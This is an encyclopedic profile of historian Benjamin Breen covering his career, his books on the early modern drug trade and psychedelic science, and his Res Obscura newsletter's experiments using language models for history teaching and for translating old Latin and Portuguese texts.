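# Benjamin Breen: historian of science and author of Res Obscura

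## Who is Benjamin Breen, and how did he become a historian of science?

Benjamin Breen (born 1985) is an American historian of science and medicine and an associate professor of history at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He trained as a specialist in the Portuguese and British empires of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, especially the drugs their merchants carried around the world. Most of his readers are not specialists and know him from *Tripping on Utopia* (2024), his book on the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the early science of psychedelic drugs, or from *Res Obscura*, his newsletter on the stranger parts of history, where he has also tested AI systems on historical sources since 2023. According to his entry in UC Santa Cruz's *Faculty by Concentration*, the *New Yorker*, the *New York Times*, *Science* and the *Wall Street Journal* all reviewed the 2024 book favorably,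 and Terry Gross interviewed him about it on the public-radio program *Fresh Air*. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, also has a contributor's biography of him.

Historians of science study how people in the past investigated nature, including what they believed about stars, plants or the human body, how they came to believe it, and whom they convinced. They care less than scientists do about whether a belief was correct, and may spend years studying chemical theories that chemists abandoned two centuries ago. Historians call the period from roughly 1500 to 1800 "early modern". A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

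### Oxford and New York

Breen first encountered the history of science at twenty, as a visiting student at Oxford around 2005. Allan Chapman, an expert on clockwork, telescopes and the seventeenth-century experimenter Robert Hooke, tutored him for about nine months. Breen recalls in *Research taste in history* (2026) that Chapman soon moved their tutorials from the history faculty building to a pub, the King's Arms, where he always ordered strong tea. Chapman came from a working-class family for whom, he once told an interviewer, going to university was about as likely as going to the Moon, but his waistcoat and manner led Breen to assume he had had an upper-class upbringing.

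The lessons began, to Breen's bafflement, with the astronomy and arithmetic of ancient Mesopotamia. Sumerian and Babylonian scribes counted in base 60, so a digit was worth sixty times as much for each place it moved to the left, rather than ten times as much as in our base 10. They wrote the product of 25 and 25, our 625, as 10 followed by 25, meaning ten sixties and twenty-five ones. For a long time they had no sign for zero, so the same mark could stand for 1, 60 or 3,600, and the reader had to work out which from the context.

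Chapman never fully explained why he wanted a twenty-year-old to do multiplication in cuneiform. Breen found the work deeply frustrating and says he never got the hang of it. But he came away believing that the history of science only makes sense to someone prepared to work hard at "useless things, alien epistemologies, and outmoded ideas" (an epistemology is, roughly, a view of what counts as knowledge). His examples include phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies gave off, and the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's scheme in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Highly intelligent people held both views. A history that moves from one correct discovery to the next cannot explain why they did. It cannot really explain the discoveries either, because the people who made them were choosing among many possible approaches, most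 of which failed.

Hindsight may have made Breen's account tidier than the events were. He published it in November 2026, about twenty-one years after the tutorials and in the year of Chapman's death, to support his claim that language models still lack "research taste", the judgment of which questions and sources are worth pursuing. Still, the rule fits his later work.

He did not go straight on to do it. The university's biographies of Breen start with his doctorate and leave out his undergraduate college, but he dates his first real job after college to 2007. He worked in New York as the assistant of a labor lawyer who drafted everything by hand on yellow legal pads and called him "college boy". As Breen tells it in *What is happening to writing?* (2026), his task was to proofread the drafts and liven them up. The job suited him. He had learned to read late, and was barely literate at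 eight, but writing had since become the one thing that opened doors for him, and he thought for a while that he might do this permanently. (Language models, he adds, could do it now.)

He usually finished by lunchtime and spent the rest of the day on Wikipedia, reading about topics such as mellified man, a medicine that old texts describe as a human corpse steeped in honey, and the traces of cocaine that one group of researchers reported in Egyptian mummies. Cocaine comes from a South American plant, so the finding would have been a sensation if it had held up, but two attempts to replicate it failed. These interests seem to foreshadow his later work as a historian of the drug trade.

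### The doctorate

Breen's doctoral advisor at the University of Texas at Austin was Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra, a historian of the Spanish empire and its sciences. Under him, Breen trained in the history of the early modern Spanish and Portuguese empires and of the Atlantic world, historians' term for Europe, Africa and the Americas studied as one connected region. In 2013 they published an article together on where Atlantic history should go next.

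Breen spent 2011–12 in Portugal on a Fulbright fellowship. That year he also held a dissertation fellowship from the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (CHSTM), a network of research libraries and museums. CHSTM's *Benjamin Breen* includes the abstract he wrote for it, which describes how medicinal drugs moved between the Americas, Africa and Asia through Portuguese hands. The drugs include opium, tobacco, cacao, cinchona (the bark that yields quinine) and ipecac (a root that induces vomiting). Breen thought the traffic began with fear of death. Europeans on the edges of an empire fell ill with diseases that their own medicine could not treat, so they turned to remedies that people nearby knew. Merchants and sailors then carried the remedies between ports, and Portuguese-speaking intermediaries, whom he calls "botanical go-betweens", passed knowledge of them to famous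 men of science in Britain, such as the chemist Robert Boyle and the physician and collector Hans Sloane.

He proposed to follow that chain using merchants' records, scientific letters, archaeology and the accounts that healers, botanists and apothecaries left in the colonies. The mixture is sensible because no single kind of record covers the whole route. A merchant's ledger, for example, may record how much bark a ship carried but not what a healer in Brazil thought it was for.

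In 2011 Breen's dissertation was titled "Cures from New Worlds", and its subtitle named only the Portuguese tropics. By the time he finished it in May 2015, the title had become "Tropical Transplantations: Drugs, Nature, and Globalization in the Portuguese and British Empires, 1640-1755". UC Santa Cruz's *Benjamin Breen* (2017), a notice welcoming him to the department, lists the final title and two of the funders who supported the writing, the McNeil Center for Early American Studies in Philadelphia and the Mellon/ACLS program for students completing dissertations. The University of Texas gave the dissertation its Outstanding Dissertation Award for 2016.

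### The Appendix

In 2012, while working on his dissertation, Breen founded *The Appendix* with three fellow graduate students in history, Felipe Fernandes Cruz, Christopher Heaney and Brian Jones. It was a quarterly online journal of what they called narrative and experimental history. Their *Launch Letter from the Founders* (Breen, Cruz and colleagues, 2012) repeated a saying that only a tenth of a historian's research ever reaches print, and offered to publish "the other nine-tenths". They presented the figure as hearsay, but any historian will recognize the problem. In a university magazine article titled *The Appendix* (Sinn, 2013), Heaney gave an example of material that he could not fit into a study of Peruvian mummies. While researching the mummies at the Smithsonian, he had come across the prophecies of one "Benjamin, the Anti Christ", a San Franciscan who predicted earthquakes,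 international war and brain paralysis.

The first issue came out on December 21, 2012, the day the Maya calendar turned over, and its theme was "The End?". The editors printed historical essays beside fiction, comics, poetry and interviews. Anyone could read the pieces free as they went up on the website over the quarter, while subscribers received the whole issue as an e-book. The Appendix's *Letter from the Editors* (2012) introduced "supernotes", which the founders devised to replace footnotes. Readers could click icons beside the text to open an original source, a map, a picture or an aside from the author. This put the evidence next to the sentence it supported, but readers could ignore it, so the story had to be good enough to work alone.

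Contributors took the invitation to experiment seriously. In a blog post also titled *The Appendix*, Cunningham (2014) singled out Maggie Greene's history of a Chinese ghost story, which runs backward from 1981 to 1381. Cruz wrote about letters and belongings he had found in an archive, from a Pan Am airliner that went down in the Amazon in the 1950s. Speaking to Sinn, Breen praised that piece for being honest about how boring archival research often is and how thrilling it becomes when something unique turns up.

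He was the journal's creative editor for the first three issues, executive editor for the fourth, and editor-in-chief for the second and final volume. In 2013 Jones had spoken of making the journal a sustainable business, and the founders had planned an eventual print edition, but *The Appendix* closed in 2015 after eight issues. According to its About page, it had published more than 150 contributors. The editors gave no reason there for closing it. The issues remain online as a static archive.

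### The false Formosan

One of Breen's own contributions, about an impostor who called himself George Psalmanazar, is a good example of his work. Psalmanazar's real name has never been discovered, but he was probably from southern France. In 1704 the fair-haired young man published a *Description of Formosa*, the island now called Taiwan, in London and passed himself off as a native of it. He made up a Formosan capital, an alphabet, a language and a religion with human sacrifices, and wrote that Formosans of leisure breakfasted on a pipe of tobacco, some tea and the blood of a viper. The Bishop of London was among those who at first believed him, and he addressed the Royal Society, England's leading scientific body, with Isaac Newton in the chair.

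Breen published two articles on Psalmanazar in 2013: "No Man Is an Island", for specialists, in the *Journal of Early Modern History*, and *Made in Taiwan?* (2013), for general readers, in The Appendix. The *Public Domain Review*, an online magazine, republished the latter almost unchanged as *Made in Taiwan?* (2018). Breen asked whether we could learn anything from a hoax like this about the world that fell for it, whereas earlier authors had mostly told the story as a funny or sad anecdote.

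Breen's main sources are Psalmanazar's own two books, the *Description* and the later *Memoirs*, a penitent autobiography published in 1764, a year after he died. Both are hard to trust, because Psalmanazar was a proven liar who withheld his real name and birthplace even as a penitent. So Breen also looks at what other people wrote about him, including a mock advertisement in *The Spectator* in 1711 for an opera in which Psalmanazar would eat children on stage, and the passage in "A Modest Proposal" where Jonathan Swift jokingly credits him with the idea of serving the poor as food.

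Breen then turns to other travelers. François Pyrard de Laval, a Frenchman, was shipwrecked in the Maldives in 1602, spent five years there as a captive and became one of the first Europeans to learn the local language. His account sold well. In the middle of the second edition, the publisher inserted a note claiming that Pierre Bergeron had really written the book, based on conversations with Pyrard. According to the note, Pyrard was always drunk, so Bergeron made him tell each story several times, at different moments, and kept only what stayed the same.

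Breen concludes that Psalmanazar's lie was unique in scale but that the man was also representative. Europeans built their overseas empires amid a great deal of fiction. Printers sold honest travel accounts, embellished ones and novels presented as memoirs, such as *Robinson Crusoe*, and ordinary readers had no reliable way to tell them apart. They also couldn't easily tell a genuine visitor, like the Chinese Catholic convert Michael Shen Fu Tsung, from a fraud. Bergeron's story supports this better than Breen spells out. Consistency was about the best test that a man in Paris could apply to a tale from the Maldives, and Psalmanazar might well have passed it. By Breen's account, his invented language was so consistent that it was still fooling linguists in the nineteenth century.

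I am less sure about "representative".

 

Breen's parallels range from satires that nobody was supposed to believe, such as Swift's island of super-intelligent horses, to sincere reports of demonic sacrifice. Psalmanazar, a deliberate impostor, fits neither category. Breen says only that he believes Psalmanazar took the cannibalism from travelers' accounts of Mesoamerica. The evidence about Psalmanazar's drug use, which first drew Breen to the case, is firmer. Psalmanazar took large daily doses of laudanum, a tincture of opium, and described the habit some sixty years before Thomas de Quincey made the subject famous. Breen counts these passages among the earliest first-hand descriptions of recreational drug abuse in Western literature.

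### Columbia and Santa Cruz

In August 2015, according to CHSTM, Breen began a postdoctoral fellowship at Columbia University's Society of Fellows. He taught classic historical texts and a class on the history of poisons. In the spring of 2016, Santa Cruz offered him a tenure-track position starting in January 2017. A report by the Heyman Center, the Society's home at Columbia, lists his term as 2015–2016, which is consistent with his leaving around the end of 2016.

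The history department at Santa Cruz did not publish its welcome to Breen as a new assistant professor until November 2017. He was still an assistant professor in April 2018, when the *Public Domain Review* ran the Psalmanazar essay, and the faculty page listed him as an associate professor in June 2025. In 2021 he received an award for faculty from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government funding body, and the American Association for the History of Medicine gave its William H. Welch Medal to his first book, *The Age of Intoxication* (2019).

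His courses in that first full year ranged well beyond his expertise in Portuguese drugs, from the science and medicine of antiquity to modern Europe and the world since 1500. He told the department that he liked history for its vastness, since anything "said, done, or thought in the past" was fair game. He was also preparing a second book, on the blurred boundary between technology and magic in the eighteenth century, but the second book he published was *Tripping on Utopia*, about the twentieth century.

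## What do his books argue?

Breen's first book, *The Age of Intoxication* (2019), grew largely out of his dissertation on the Portuguese and British drug trades. In it, he argues that the division between medicines and illicit drugs is fairly recent, and that the Europeans who drew it cared at least as much about who used a drug as about what it did to the body. His second, *Tripping on Utopia* (2024), is about a circle of twentieth-century scientists who had high hopes for psychedelics.

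### The museum and the drug market

In *The Age of Intoxication*, Breen asks how drug dealing came to be separated from pharmacy. In the period he studies, he writes, there was no barrier between "the drug dealer and the pharmacist". He opens the book at the Miradouro do Adamastor, a small plaza in Lisbon. At night, dealers sell MDMA, hashish and cocaine at its south end, while the Museum of Pharmacy stands behind a tall iron fence at the north end. Between them is a statue of Adamastor, the giant in Portugal's sixteenth-century national epic who tries to stop Vasco da Gama from reaching the drugs of the Indies. Many of the dealers are recent immigrants from Brazil, Angola or Mozambique, so they came to Lisbon along the routes of the old empire.

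In the sixteenth century, the word "drug" had a much broader meaning than it does now. Breen explains in his dissertation, *Tropical transplantations*, that a *droga* could be cinnamon, mercury or musk as well as tobacco or opium. By the middle of the seventeenth century, people were starting to use the word for something exotic, valuable, psychoactive and possibly illicit.

Breen traces the change along the trade routes. Colonists in the Amazon hunted for new remedies. He calls this invention rather than discovery, presumably because a root became a drug only once somebody had named it, decided what it cured and found a buyer. Apothecaries and drug merchants then worked the raw materials into compound medicines. In Angola, Europeans consulted African healers whom they also called *feiticeiros*, or sorcerers. In Europe, people adopted some of these substances and condemned others. Gisele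 Conceição of the University of Porto, reviewing the book for the journal *Dynamis* in *Reseñas* (2021), counted among its main contributions the argument that a drug came to seem legal or illegal depending on how Europeans had absorbed it into their own culture.

The Lisbon physician João Curvo Semedo, the subject of Breen's chapter in a 2018 collection edited by Paula Findlen, shows how blurred the trade was. Semedo sold a remedy called a *bezoartico*, after bezoars, stones from animals' stomachs that doctors prized as antidotes. In a 1706 pamphlet he boasted that it was "sold throughout the kingdom". He said that it had sixteen ingredients and that its effects were "practically miracles", but he would not say what the ingredients were. Any apothecary could have made the remedy from a printed recipe, and Breen's explanation for the secrecy is that the early modern drug business depended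 on sellers knowing things that buyers did not.

But Semedo was more than a quack. He cited Protestant advocates of chemical medicine and the theories of Descartes, which most people would not expect of a doctor in Catholic Lisbon. His views on fevers were closer to those of Galen, the ancient authority whom the chemists were attacking.

Customers in London were just as hard to classify. The experimenter Robert Hooke, on whom Breen's Oxford tutor was an expert, kept a diary in the 1670s. *Introduction to intoxicants and early modern European globalization* (James and Withington 2022) describes what he consumed. Hooke took laudanum and opium until he began to hear of people "killed by opium". He tried cannabis, which he knew as "bangue", and acquired a lasting taste for chocolate and then tea. One entry includes "Took laudanum. Sweat till noon". He seems to have started on opiates for his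 health and may have continued for pleasure, but the diary does not always show which reason he had.

Opium is a fair test of the thesis. Breen points out that the poppy is native to western Europe, although Europeans came to imagine it as a product of the Orient. Chemists isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century. The two drugs act on the body in much the same way, yet hospitals use morphine every day, while raw opium is illegal in most countries. Culture helps explain why raw opium acquired such a foreign and sinister reputation, but it cannot fully explain the drugs' different legal status, because a doctor can measure a dose of morphine far more reliably.

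Breen describes the Atlantic slave trade as a commerce in psychoactive drugs as well as in people, and says that the Scientific Revolution owed something to curiosity about how the new drugs affected the mind and body. Tobacco is the clearest example of the link between drugs and slavery. In *Our Strange Addiction*, an excerpt from the book, Breen identifies the 1610s as a key decade in tobacco's spread and describes tobacco as a key driver of the slave trade. The book's title, *The Age of Intoxication*, deliberately challenges the old label "Age of Reason". He thinks the globalization of drugs was "arguably even more transformative" than the ideas of the Enlightenment. The "arguably" is warranted, because there is no common scale for comparing the effects of drugs and ideas.

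### Prizes and complaints

The book won the Welch Medal in 2021. The American Association for the History of Medicine awards the medal for a book of outstanding scholarly merit in medical history from the previous five calendar years, according to UCLA's *Elizabeth O’Brien Wins William H. Welch Medal for Surgery and Salvation* (2025). The association had already recognized work in this area, giving the 2019 medal to Pablo Gómez for a book on healing in the early modern Caribbean (*Past Welch Winners*).

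Historians mostly liked *The Age of Intoxication*. Rankin (2021) reviewed it for *Isis*, a leading journal in the history of science. The bookseller Akademibokhandeln quotes the *Isis* review as calling the book "thoroughly enjoyable" and an important addition to work on early modern pharmaceuticals, and quotes a review in the *Journal of Modern History* as calling it "provocative".

Conceição also admired the book, but she had a serious complaint. She wrote that in nearly three hundred pages Breen did not even mention the important work that historians in Brazil, Portugal, Mexico and Spain had published on these subjects over the previous twenty years. She thought the omission was worst on tobacco, chocolate and cinchona bark. The gap is awkward in a book about how much northern Europe owed to the Portuguese-speaking world, but it does not refute the argument, and Conceição did not say that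 it did. She argued that Breen would have gained a lot from a debate already well established outside English.

James and Withington raise a different problem, which affects the whole field. They prefer "intoxicants" to "drugs" as a category of analysis because "drugs" carries so much modern ideology, and because people who use the word now usually leave out alcohol and caffeine. Breen can reply that the history of the word is part of his subject. But readers who repeatedly see "the global drug trade" may well think of something more like cocaine than cinnamon.

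### The drugs that stayed at home

In *The Failed Globalization of Psychedelic Drugs in the Early Modern World* (2021), Breen examines why peyote and ayahuasca did not spread around the world as tobacco, cacao and cinchona did, a question historians call the "puzzle of distribution". Peyote is a small cactus containing mescaline, and ayahuasca is a psychedelic brew from the Amazon. Both were central to many societies in the Americas before Columbus.

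He borrows the early modern idea of transplantation. Someone who wanted to establish a drug in a new country needed the plant, the knowledge of how to prepare it, a place to take it and some agreement about what taking it meant. Peyote and ayahuasca came with so many religious meanings, customs and objects that merchants could not easily turn them into ordinary goods.

Hooke's diary illustrates the opposite case. London's first coffeehouse had opened only in 1651, yet by the 1670s he was visiting at least one every day. He never came to like coffee, but he went for the company and had chocolate, alcohol and tobacco instead. Coffeehouses had arrived along with the new drugs and gave people a place to consume almost any of them. Peyote had no similar venue. The Inquisition had banned it in Mexico in 1620, as Dawson (2018) notes in a chapter on the drug's legal history.

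Simpler explanations are that peyote and ayahuasca often make people vomit and that their effects last for hours. But ipecac sold well as a medicine because it made people vomit, so nausea can't be the whole explanation. Tobacco and cacao are a harder problem for Breen, because they also had religious meanings in the Americas and Europeans ignored most of them. His explanation works only if those meanings were easier to separate from a pipe or a cup of chocolate than from a peyote ceremony. That is plausible, since a smoker notices an effect within minutes and can carry on a conversation, but it means that pharmacology matters more than his emphasis on culture suggests.

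Peyote eventually spread within North America in a new setting, the Native American Church, which combined elements of Christianity with older traditions, including the ritual use of the cactus. Breen's second book begins with an anthropologist who came across the practice.

### Mead, Bateson and the science of the mind

Margaret Mead (1901–1978) was already famous for her work on adolescence in Samoa when she went to Nebraska in 1930 to study the Omaha. Many of them had joined the Native American Church after losing their land and much of their way of life. Mead thought peyote was helping them make a new culture, according to Shullenberger's *Turn on, Tune in, Write Code*, a review in the *New Atlantis*. Breen told Michigan Public (2024) that she came to see peyote use as a modern way to cope with rapid technological change, and as potentially useful far beyond the Omaha.

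Her third husband, the English anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1904–1980), supplied much of the theory. Brockman (2004), in *Gregory Bateson*, credits him as the first to apply cybernetics to the social sciences. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and then responds to the result. Mead and Bateson both took part in the Macy conferences, which brought mathematicians, engineers, psychologists and anthropologists together from 1946 to work out how widely the idea could be applied.

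Bateson applied the idea to the family. In his "double bind" theory of schizophrenia, a child repeatedly receives contradictory messages from someone it depends on, such as a parent who asks for affection and then stiffens at a hug. The child cannot obey both messages or point out the contradiction, and each response provokes more contradictory messages. Psychiatrists no longer accept this as the cause of schizophrenia, but the way of thinking is important to Breen's story. If a disturbed mind is a self-perpetuating loop, interrupting it might help, and the same could be true of a society preparing for nuclear war.

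Some people in Mead's circle thought LSD might be that something. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Historian Benjamin Breen explores the troubled birth of psychedelic science*, Mead and Bateson believed psychedelics could enlighten the world and help save it from nuclear destruction. A review in the magazine Compact describes the group as mostly anti-Communists with close ties to the US national-security state who, like the Communists, wanted to remake human nature from above, but by changing consciousness instead of the economy.

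The ties went back to the Second World War, when Mead and Bateson worked with a team that explored hypnosis and mind-altering drugs as weapons against fascism. In the 1950s their acquaintances included people directly involved in MKULTRA, the CIA program that tested LSD and other drugs on people, some without their knowledge. Reason's *Tripping on Utopia Complicates the History of Psychedelics* (2024) reports that Bateson backed away in horror, while Mead kept up her CIA connections for years.

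The American physician John C. Lilly applied the science of communication to dolphins. According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of *Tripping on Utopia*, with money from NASA, he gave LSD to dolphins and to himself in an effort to teach the dolphins to talk. Bateson worked at Lilly's laboratory in the Virgin Islands for a time in the 1960s. The dolphins did not learn English, but the project would have seemed less absurd to people trained in cybernetics, because a dolphin and a person exchanging signals form a feedback system.

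### How much did Mead know?

*Tripping on Utopia* (Breen, 2024) offers firm evidence of Mead's curiosity about LSD, from a document in her papers at the Library of Congress. Her work with the Omaha, her wartime service, and some of her associates' links to MKULTRA are also documented, although the CIA destroyed most of the program's files in 1973. For the rest of his case, Breen relies on the fragments that survived and what one review excerpted on Book Marks fairly calls "a convincing mass of circumstantial evidence".

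Breen begins to draw inferences when he connects these points. Mead's interest in LSD came roughly a quarter of a century after Nebraska, and treating the peyote meetings as the origin of psychedelic science is an interpretation. Another reviewer quoted by Book Marks was intrigued by what would have happened if Mead had publicly endorsed psychedelics in the mid-1950s, which is a good question but not one that can be settled from archives.

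Michigan Public said that Mead and Bateson's research "led to" the CIA's secret experiments, but *Reason*'s reviewer said only that their social circles overlapped with the people who ran the experiments. The weaker claim is much easier to support. Mead could have stayed on good terms with the CIA for years without knowing that it was drugging people who had not consented, and her contacts alone cannot show that she approved.

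Bateson's daughter Nora, from a later marriage, has attacked the book more fundamentally, arguing that Breen misread archival documents and got facts wrong. According to the introduction to Bateson's *Communication is Sacred*, Breen published a detailed rebuttal to criticisms from the Bateson Idea Group in his newsletter. Nora then set her critique aside and wrote an essay on why her father's and Mead's ideas matter now, saying that "a rebuttal to a rebuttal" would only lead to endless bickering about old documents. Breen said that how central Mead and Bateson were to psychedelic history is open to interpretation.

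That concession matters because their central role distinguishes the book from other histories of LSD. But Nora Bateson's family connection does not settle the dispute in her favor. She was nine in 1976, according to the introduction to an interview with Mead and Bateson reposted as *first and second order cybernetics* (2018), so she was born after most of the events in question and also depends on the documents.

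*Reason*'s reviewer was more concerned with what the story means, and thought Breen had shown that people saw psychedelics as tools of both liberation and control well before the 1960s, whoever was right about the details. This seems right regardless of how much Mead knew.

### The James family

Breen's next project goes further back, to the psychologist and philosopher William James (1842–1910) and the automation of life and thought. He gave a talk about it at Johns Hopkins University, titled "Surveillance Science", and discussed it in *Interview with Benjamin Breen* on the university's podcast, For the Medical Record. He had become interested in how the history of science changes when historians look at the relatives of its great men, and in when people began to think of themselves as something like machines. He is also planning a book on animal extinctions.

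Of the five James siblings, Breen concentrates on William, the novelist Henry and the diarist Alice. He estimates that their father moved them between cities in Europe and America more than twenty times during their childhood. Alice spent much of her life ill with what doctors called neurasthenia, a vague nervous exhaustion that they blamed on the telegraph and women's literacy, among other things. William had the same diagnosis and went through a suicidal period. Breen treats Alice as a kind of "patient zero" for modern epidemics of mental illness, and thinks she partly saw herself that way. He is wary, though, of explaining William's ideas by his childhood. He says no one should conclude that William, who rejected his father's religious views, wrote *The Varieties of Religious Experience* because of his father.

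The other part of the project is about data. In the 1880s and 1890s, scientists began collecting information about ordinary people on a large scale, through questionnaires, surveys and physical measurements. Francis Galton, the English founder of eugenics, kept records of fingerprints and reaction times. Breen dates the modern drive to collect data to this period rather than to the years after the Second World War. It could be dated earlier, since the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet was already calculating the traits of an "average man" in the 1830s.

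Breen's best example is the Hallucination Census, which James organized with the Society for Psychical Research, a British group that investigated telepathy and apparitions. The organizers posted letters and public notices asking mentally healthy people to describe any hallucinations they had experienced. Teams on two continents spent years sorting the replies into a card index. Many people described a vision of a relative who, they later learned, had just died. Galton had inspired some of the methods, but Breen thinks the organizers used them for nearly the opposite purpose. Galton measured people to find out who was above or below the norm, while the census gave its organizers grounds for doubting that there was a single normal mind.

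Breen sees a line from James's ideas to AI. James thought consciousness was a product of evolution and shaped by what it attends to, and he judged ideas by their practical results. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also relies on a mechanism called attention, which computes how much weight to give each word in a text when interpreting the others. Breen acknowledges that this differs from human attention, and the shared word is weak evidence of influence.

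His other technical example is inaccurate, but correcting it helps his argument. He describes reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward, as Darwinian, with developers keeping the versions of a model that perform best. That is closer to an evolutionary algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single model according to the rewards it receives, and it draws more on experiments on how animals learn. Edward Thorndike, who ran some of the earliest of these experiments in the 1890s, had studied with James at Harvard.

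The book is at an early stage, and Breen has not decided how far to present it as a prehistory of AI. He finds the 1890s strikingly like the present, with arguments over tariffs, a cult of manliness and fear that technology was causing people to degenerate, but he does not want to claim that one period caused the other. He plans to end the book in 1914. Editors have already published many of the family's letters, so he is looking for what they missed, such as notes on the backs of letters and slips of paper that fall out of books.

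## How did Res Obscura lead him to write about AI?

Breen started *Res Obscura* as a blog in 2010, two years before *The Appendix*, and for most of its first decade he wrote about odd things he had found in the archives. AI became a regular subject after he moved the blog to Substack, a newsletter platform, in 2023, the year he began using ChatGPT in his teaching. He has since built several history games and a research tool with language models, and has had to work hard to stop the models from making things up.

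### A catalogue of obscure things

Breen began the blog at 25, when he was a second-year doctoral student sharing a 1920s bungalow in Austin with two roommates. He believed that bloggers should try to post every day, he recalls in *Reflections on 15 Years of Writing a Niche History Blog*. "Res Obscura" is Latin for "a hidden thing", though he says it could also mean "dark matter", and he subtitled the blog "a catalogue of obscure things". In *Res Obscura*, a review for World History Commons, Joanna Lee of Monash University compared the blog to a cupboard of curios. Breen wrote about why so many seventeenth-century paintings show monkeys getting drunk and about drug advertising through the ages, and he had a tag for posts on cannibalism.

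A typical post from *Res Obscura* (2011) starts with a Mughal painting of 1618, in which the emperor Jahangir turns away from King James I of England to talk to a Sufi holy man. The artist, Bichitr, painted himself into the scene holding a small picture of animals, and Breen asks why the animals are there. That leads him to a portrait of a turkey by another court painter, Mansur. Turkeys come from Mexico, and Jahangir's advisors couldn't guess where this one was from. According to Jahangir's own chronicle, he had sent a servant to the Portuguese port of Goa to buy any rarities he could find, and the servant came back with the turkey and several other strange animals.

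The post's ending is weaker than its detective work. Breen calls the turkey a harbinger of European power in Asia, and says that the British, French and Dutch had made serious territorial gains by the reign of Jahangir's grandson Aurangzeb. That is too early for India, where Aurangzeb defeated the English East India Company in a war that ended in 1690, and made it pay compensation. Fifteen years after writing the post, Breen cited it in *Using Opus 5.5 to discover a new eyewitness record of the dodo* (2026) as part of the specialist knowledge behind his search.

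Lee found no new posts on the blog after 2019. Breen says it ended during the pandemic, when he was finishing *Tripping on Utopia*. He relaunched it on Substack in early July 2023, planning an original piece every week. In his introduction to the newsletter, *Res Obscura* (2023), he wrote that popular history usually leaves out the confusing sources and conflicting accounts that historians work with, and that he wanted the public to see more of them. Substack reminded him of history blogging around 2010.

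On August 4, 2023, Breen counted a little over 1,100 readers. The undated *Res Obscura* entry in Sidestack, a newsletter directory, lists more than 5,000 free subscribers.

### Plague in the classroom

Breen was interested in language models before he started the newsletter. In 2019 he was curious about poetry written by GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. He wrote *Tripping on Utopia*, which has chapters on cybernetics, in the years that followed. He gives reasons other than the book for his interest in AI, and the dates alone can't establish whether the book led him to it.

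He began trying ChatGPT in his classes in January 2023, weeks after its release. That spring he wrote prompts that turned it into a game about the plague of 1348 for his medieval history students. The journalist Virginia Postrel described the game in Reason's *The Future of AI Is Helping Us Discover the Past* (2024). Students could play a traveler passing through Damascus, a disreputable apothecary in Paris or an upstanding city councilor in Pistoia. ChatGPT generated a scene, such as penitents whipping themselves outside the apothecary's window, and the student chose the character's response from a list or made one up. ChatGPT then continued the story.

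In the Damascus version, the player woke in a caravanserai (an inn for merchants) to the shouts of the official who oversaw the bazaars. Breen prompted ChatGPT to give each character a social class, a first memory and an odd dream from the day before, and to end the game at the tenth turn, which left less time for the story to drift.

One student, playing an Italian physician named Guilbert, fought the plague with perfume. Another fled to the forest and became a hermit, and others led peasant revolts, some of them successful. Breen wrote that engagement "was unlike anything I've seen", and that students who usually sat at the back looking bored joined in. This was his own impression, and some of the enthusiasm may have come from the novelty of the assignment.

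Afterwards, each student wrote a paper on how accurately the game had depicted its setting. The paper was Breen's main safeguard against hallucinations, the false details that language models produce in the same confident tone as true ones. The assignment is hard for beginners because accurate details can seem wrong. Guilbert's perfume, for example, sounds like a blunder, but physicians in 1348 blamed the plague on corrupted air and recommended strong scents against it.

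The unsigned *2023 HistoryLens Prompt* (2023), which appears to be Breen's, instead starts with a primary source that the user supplies. It instructs ChatGPT to examine the source before setting the scene and offering three characters to play. Breen later returned to the idea of having the model work from a document.

When he wrote about the simulations in September 2023, he predicted that language models would "elevate the importance of the humanities" because they depend on text, and humanities classes teach critical reading. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, called the post "absolutely fascinating" and has linked to Breen's work several times since.

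### Noonday demons

For his first book, Breen spent nine months in Portuguese archives, much of it skimming medical manuals for drugs from outside Europe. A 600-page manual might mention only one or two. In his next experiment, described in *Translating Latin demonology manuals with GPT-4 and Claude* (October 2023), he tested whether language models could help with that sort of work.

Breen picked a passage at random from a 1599 book on demons by the Jesuit Martin Del Rio. Google's software had converted the scanned page into text with many errors, which he left in. He typed by hand only the beginnings and ends of sentences that ran into neighboring columns, since a Latin verb may be far from the words it governs. He then gave the text to GPT-4, to Microsoft's Bing, which used a version of GPT-4, and to Anthropic's Claude 2.

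The passage is about the "noonday demon" of Psalm 91. GPT-4 got confused by a remark about Hebrew. Bing mistranslated the Latin *incursu*, "attack", as "from the bending [of the sun]", because early printers used a long *s* that looks like an *f* and the word had come through as *incurfu*. Claude translated it as "incursion". It also summarized the passage well and explained in brackets that Jannes and Jambres were Egyptian magicians who opposed Moses. Breen thought Claude's translation was the best.

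Bing did better than Claude on the Hebrew, though. Hebrew is written mainly in consonants, with small marks for the vowels. The same three consonants can spell *davar*, "word" or "thing", or *dever*, "pestilence". Del Rio wants the reading with "six points", the two sets of three dots in *dever*. Bing's translation correctly has "death or pestilence". Claude's attaches the six points to *davar*, translates the word as "demon" and rules out "death or plague".

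Claude also credited a story about Libyan monsters to "Dionysius of Libya". Bing gave "Dion's Libyan History", which is probably closer, since the Greek orator Dio Chrysostom told a story about man-eating creatures in Libya. Breen, who describes his Latin as intermediate, did not mention either problem. Such errors are easy to miss in a fluent translation with helpful notes.

He then gave Claude large blocks of the book and asked for a table of the types of demon in it, with page numbers. He found one of the demons on the page Claude had given, but some of the other page numbers were wrong, perhaps because many of the numbers printed in the book were smudged.

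The last test was in Portuguese, which Breen reads much better, so his verdict is more reliable. He gave GPT-4 a page from a 1707 collection of cases by João Curvo Semedo, the Lisbon physician with the secret remedy. The patient had spent years rubbing mercury ointment into other people and could no longer move, or even hold a needle. She told Semedo that not knowing what was killing her troubled her more than dying did. He blamed mercury absorbed through her hands and prescribed gold leaf in broth. Breen judged the translation to be as good as a human expert's.

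Breen concluded that language models would be extremely useful to historians but would not replace them. He imagined using one as a "polymathic research assistant to supply you with leads". A wrong page number in a lead does little harm, because the historian will look up the page anyway.

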